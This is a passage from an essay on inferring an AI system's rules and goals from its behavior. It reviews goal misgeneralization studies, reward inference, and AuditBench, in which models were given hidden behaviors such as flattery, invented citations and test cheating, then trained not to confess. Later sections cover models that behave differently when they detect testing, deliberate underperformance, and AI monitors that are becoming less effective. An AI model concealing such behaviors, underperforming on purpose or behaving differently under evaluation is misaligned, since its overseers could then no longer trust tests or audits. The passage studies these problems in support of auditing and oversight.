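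A model can also run good tests and still fail if it looks for the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about the words themselves, such as all of them starting with the same letter. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so the success rates may be out of date.

### Choosing queries or receiving data

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn more from queries they choose than from random observations. It mainly studied GPT-4o, which had to work out three kinds of hidden rule: programs that process lists of numbers, rules that generate strings of letters, and an equation that determines which of two baskets of goods a consumer prefers.

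GPT-4o's performance peaked at about 10 random observations, and giving it up to 100 didn't help. Bayesian methods designed for each task kept improving with the same data. When GPT-4o began with 10 random observations and then chose up to 50 queries, it also kept improving on all three tasks, though it didn't fully close the gap with the Bayesian methods.

For the strings, some of this advantage may have come from GPT-4o's queries getting "no" answers. The random observations were all strings that the hidden rule had generated, so they could never refute a guess that was too broad. In one case, the rule was some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o learned from a query that the rule could not generate ABBBCCCC and concluded that the numbers of As and Bs had to match.

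The researchers then gave the queries and answers from one run of GPT-4o to another run as ordinary observations. The second run had the same data but did worse on all three tasks. Llama-3.3-70B also learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. A query may be most useful to the model that chose it because it tests that model's current guess. But the second run of GPT-4o also lacked the first run's written analysis, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing queries from the benefit of reasoning about them. Letting GPT-4o analyze the data freely before choosing queries raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 for programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 for strings. A record of tests is probably more useful to others if it includes the guess behind each test.

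### Asking or assuming

A language model faces a similar choice when a user's request is ambiguous. If someone asks for a list of senior employees, "senior" could refer to age, rank or years at the company. The model can ask, or act on a guess and let the user correct it. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, examined what four models do in such cases. A simulated user had a fixed set of preferences and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgment.

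Without instructions about ambiguity, all four models usually made an assumption. On ambiguous factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask about any ambiguity it noticed, its average fell to 0.28. But it repeated 1.83 questions per conversation, up from 0.12, and conversations became more than twice as long. The researchers then reviewed 600 conversations for recurring mistakes and wrote a more detailed prompt about when and what to ask. The table shows the share of GPT-5.4's conversations that had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

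| Instructions | Factual questions | Database queries | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 24.6% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed prompt | 39.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Asking an irrelevant question has the same flaw as testing 8, 10, 12, because no answer to it would change what the model should do. One example from the study is asking whether a chart should show a sum or an average when the request already implies which one.

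A wrong assumption and an unnecessary question count equally in the table, but one can be much worse than the other. The simulated user corrected every wrong assumption, whereas a real user may never notice that a list sorts employees by age instead of by rank. Even if the user does notice, asking first can save time. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of misreading a request, and a mistake would take an hour to fix. Assuming would then waste 12 minutes on average, so the model should ask if the user can answer in one minute.

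## When later cases differ from the tested ones

A rule that passes enough random tests is unlikely to have a high error rate on similar cases, but it can still fail badly when the mix of cases changes. The observer who missed the clerk's signature requirement was right about 99.5% of claims, but only because few claims had a receipt and no signature. At a branch whose managers are often away, 60% of claims might be like that, and the observer's rule would get all of them wrong.

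If the original record contained no such claims, it fitted the rules with and without the signature requirement equally well. That ambiguity existed before the move to the branch, but claims on which the two rules disagree were rare then and became common afterward.

### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the far end of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

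On the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" called for the same actions and earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor either goal. An observer who watched only those levels couldn't have told which one the agent had learned. Moving the coin separated these two goals, but an agent that runs past the coin could still be following either "reach the end" or "keep moving right."

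### Training on cases that separate two goals

Including some levels with the coin elsewhere can prevent the problem, and in CoinRun 2% was enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when such levels are rarer. In one example, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze, usually in the top left corner. Going straight to the corner works as well as looking for the cheese unless the cheese is somewhere else.

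Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner then earns at most 0.001 less, on average, than a perfect mouse. Training usually stops at a policy close to the best one, so if "close" means within 0.01, it could stop at the corner policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for average reward can produce the wrong goal whenever the share of mazes that separate it from the right one is no larger than this tolerance, though the theorem doesn't give the probability of that outcome.

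Their alternative is to minimize the mouse's largest regret across all mazes, where regret is how far its reward falls short of the best possible in a maze. A perfect mouse that can see the whole maze has no regret in any maze. If a mouse's largest regret is at most 0.01, it loses at most 0.01 in any maze, and so at most 0.01 on average over any mix of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner fails this test because it has high regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those mazes are.

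Practical methods approximate this by estimating the regret in each maze and training more on mazes where it is high. Unlike a solver that searches for inputs on which two known rules disagree, they don't need a description of the wrong goal. The researchers compared two such methods with ordinary training in three grid worlds. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of them until about 10% of the mazes separated the goals, and in the third until about 1% did. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the mazes separated the goals. The most advanced version, which also edited mazes and used the exact regret, was highly robust in all three worlds even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

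A training program rarely has access to the exact regret, though. When the same method estimated regret from the best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The mouse seldom did well by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the program had no good score to use for comparison.

All these methods also need a reward that is correct in the unusual mazes. A designer who never imagined cheese outside the corner may not have written one, just as the forum moderator may never have thought about free sofas.

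### Predicting which goal an agent learned

An observer who can't change the training may still be able to predict its results. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent that always reaches red crosses might be pursuing crosses, red things or only red crosses. In the main analysis, 12 agents learned a single goal and 96 learned two goals in sequence. The researchers then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, recording which object in the maze it reached first. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that never appeared in training.

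The agents' choices in these new mazes were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores set the odds that the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. At least for agents like these, a modest number of tests outside the training conditions can therefore reveal a lot about other unfamiliar cases.

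Shape generally influenced the agents more than color, and crosses had the strongest effect. An observer who knows how similar agents generalize therefore has a reason to give "crosses" a higher prior than "red things", although both rules fit every training maze equally well.

Earlier goals also affected the agent's preferences. An agent trained to reach blue rings and then red crosses still tended to value features of the blue rings. If the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the second goal's other feature mattered less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two such goals could significantly change the agent's final preferences. Two agents that both finish their training on red crosses may therefore act alike when the goal is a red cross but make different choices in other cases.

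Brown and Young also developed a method that represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training changes them. It predicted the agents' choices well from their training history, even for types of training it hadn't been fitted to. The agents were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, so the particular patterns may not apply to language models. But the study shows that a training history can distinguish between agents when a record of their recent behavior can't.

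### A medical AI with two possible world models

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its behavior in a new setting, because the agent's choices also depend on what it believes about causes. Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent acts as if it had a *world model*, an account of what causes what, and picks the action with the best expected result. They also assume that the agent has learned the true effects of its actions in the original setting. These assumptions exclude the problem of separating goals from errors, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the agent's beliefs about the new setting.

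Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The AI and the observer know how often each treatment succeeds among patients with healthy and unhealthy blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. The table shows two world models that fit the entire original record. Patients fall into five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type.

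| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works without the second drug | What works with it, first model | What works with it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | B | B | B |
| 2 | unhealthy | B | neither | A |
| 3 | unhealthy | A | B | A |
| 4 | healthy | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | unhealthy | neither | B | A |
| Success rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

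An AI with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A. More records of the original patients would not show which model the AI has. The models agree about patients whose blood pressure is healthy anyway, and disagree about what happens when a drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%.

The same reasoning shows when an observer can rule out an action. Treatment B works for the 40% of patients in types 1 and 4, so its success rate with the second drug must be at least 40%. Treatment A works for only half of those patients, which guarantees a success rate of at least 20%, but it might work for all of the remaining 60%, so its rate could be as high as 80%. To rule out A, the observer would need B's lowest possible rate to be above A's highest.

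Let p be the share of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, and let a and b be the success rates of the two treatments among those patients. If the AI knows nothing else about the patients and the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out A exactly when

p × b > p × a + (1 − p).

The last term is the share of patients for whom the record contains no relevant information. In the example, b is 1 and a is 0.5, so p would have to be above two thirds, but p is only 40%. If p is one half or less, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even if one always succeeded and the other always failed. The result depends on how common the new condition was in the original setting and how much better one action did under it.

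Bellot and colleagues prove a more general version for agents that know other facts about each case. Watching the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule anything out from the record. Weaker assumptions about the agent also loosen the bounds. In the example, B can be worse than A by at most 40 percentage points, or 55 if the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly inaccurate.

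Knowledge about causes can remove the ambiguity. The patients with healthy blood pressure might also be fitter, which could be why B worked so well for them. If the observer and the AI both know that these patients are otherwise like everyone else, B should succeed for 100% of the new patients and A for 50%, so the observer can predict that the AI will choose B.

Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behavior at all. One definition of fairness requires that a decision's expected result would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's observed behavior can never rule out that it believes its decisions are fair in this sense, or establish that it is even close to believing so.

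### Inferring a language model's objective

Developers of a language model usually know what reward they used in training but not what objective the model learned. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer this objective from the model's outputs. Because many rewards fit the same behavior, its method produces a distribution over possible rewards instead of a single one.

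The researchers first trained a model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then collected pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the trained model. A fixed list of numbers φ describes each continuation, and its inferred reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, θ · φ. The method models the probability that the trained model's text is the better of the two as

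σ(α θ · (φ_trained − φ_original)),

where σ turns any number into a probability and α sets how sharply the probability responds to the difference. The method starts with a broad distribution over the weights θ and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs.

The distribution narrowed in every round, and predictions improved. The researchers also used the average inferred reward to train the original model again, which is a harder test than predicting pairs. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive or broken text. With rewards from later rounds, its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward. On a second task about helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the better answer about 73% of the time.

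The distribution can still narrow around a wrong objective if the true one can't be written as a weighted sum of the chosen numbers. Bou and colleagues could check their results against the true reward because they had chosen it, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model couldn't make this check.

The method's uncertainty about a text's reward can also indicate when its answer may be unreliable. This uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with how different the text was from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the math, because uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect on a weighted sum when the numbers being weighted are far from their usual values. The warning should work for text that looks unfamiliar, but it could miss an ordinary-looking prompt on which the model makes an exception.

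*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, focuses on pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It requires a clear difference in reward between the two texts in each of these pairs and proves that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But the two texts' true rewards may be nearly equal in some of these pairs, and the requirement would then eliminate the true reward, much as a mislabeled example eliminates the intended rule.

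### Auditing models with planted behaviors

An auditor often doesn't know which kind of objective or habit to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this more open-ended task by planting 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviors included flattering the user, inventing citations and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The combinations of behavior, planting method and training method made 56 models.

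The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one more tool. After questioning the model, it listed ten guesses about the planted behavior, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, with another AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
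| Have the model write the user's next message, with another AI writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Choose how the model's answer begins, with another AI writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

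The three best tools helped because they produced a wide range of inputs. One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An investigator who never mentions Anthropic will see nothing unusual, however long the conversation. One of the tools had the model write the user's messages, and the model wrote users who said they worked there. The investigator followed this up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely succeeded with chat alone.

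Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed a behavior. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and from training that explicitly penalized confessions. On those models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A successful run could include nine wrong guesses, so these success rates don't measure how often an auditor would reach the right conclusion. A stronger investigator might find more of the behaviors, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely during ordinary training.

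### Systems that can tell when someone is testing them

Testing is even harder if the system can respond to signs of a test. A clerk might check signatures only on claims marked for audit. If the auditor looks only at marked claims, this clerk will have the same record as one who always checks, and auditing more marked claims won't tell the two apart.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states a general result about when tests cannot distinguish two AI systems. Suppose one system always complies with its specification and another complies whenever it detects signs of testing. If each possible response is as likely from one system as from the other throughout the tests, then so is each possible test record. No method that uses only those records can tell the systems apart, even if they behave very differently in real use.

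The result relies on the strong assumptions that the conditional system is possible and that it never slips during a test, so it doesn't show that any particular model behaves this way. The system needn't be trying to deceive anyone, since it may have learned a habit that depends on features common in tests and rare elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro also shows that a system's behavior can differ between tests and real use only to the extent that the system has information about whether it is being tested. In a simple version of this limit, half of all cases are tests, and the best possible guess from what the system can see is right 55% of the time. The frequency of any kind of action can then differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and real use. If the best guess is right 95% of the time, the difference can reach 90 points. More realistic tests therefore provide stronger evidence.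 But even with a 10-point limit, a harmful action that never happens in tests could happen in one real case in ten.

Some models do behave differently in tests. Santos-Grueiro cites earlier work in which language models adapted to assessment settings, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without acting any differently. If it is just as suspicious during real use, its suspicion isn't evidence that it is in a test. To judge how well test results predict behavior in real use, an observer would need to know how often the model suspects a test in each setting and whether its behavior changes when it does. Without that information, good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

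### Evidence beyond outputs

When a model is asked which rule it follows, its answer is another output, subject to the same limits, and training it to answer honestly runs into the same ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples without any mistakes. The AI could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full reward in training, but they give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

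Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor any of the policies that do equally well in training, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. This leaves open the possibility that training happens to favor honest answers. Brown and Young's agents did favor some goals over others that fitted equally well, but their bias toward shapes gives no reason to expect a bias toward honesty. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will predict them, because this earns more reward than honesty.

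Evidence from inside a model can, in principle, distinguish two rules that give the same outputs in every test. If researchers found the internal activity that represents being in a test, they could suppress it and see whether the model's behavior changed. In AuditBench, an AI investigator looked for a planted bias against AI regulation. It found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it also had a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model. The tool listed concepts related to regulation, which the investigator then asked about. But the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs when another AI wrote varied text prompts.

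Internal evidence was less useful on models trained with penalties for confessing, where tools that examined or changed internal activity lowered the average success rate by almost four percentage points. The honesty adjustment often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads. The investigator could also fail to use accurate evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The tool showed concepts related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

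Researchers also have to work out what an internal pattern means, usually by observing when it is active, which again gives them a finite set of cases. A pattern that seems to represent "follow the rules" might represent "follow the rules when someone is checking". Santos-Grueiro describes telling these apart as an open problem.

Monitoring a system in real use avoids some of this difficulty, because the observer sees the cases that matter instead of imitations of them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a common arrangement in which one AI reviews another's actions and written reasoning and can stop it before it does harm. Such a monitor can catch a departure from the inferred rule in a case that nobody thought to test, but it can miss a harmful action that looks ordinary, or reasoning that the model doesn't write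 down. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.
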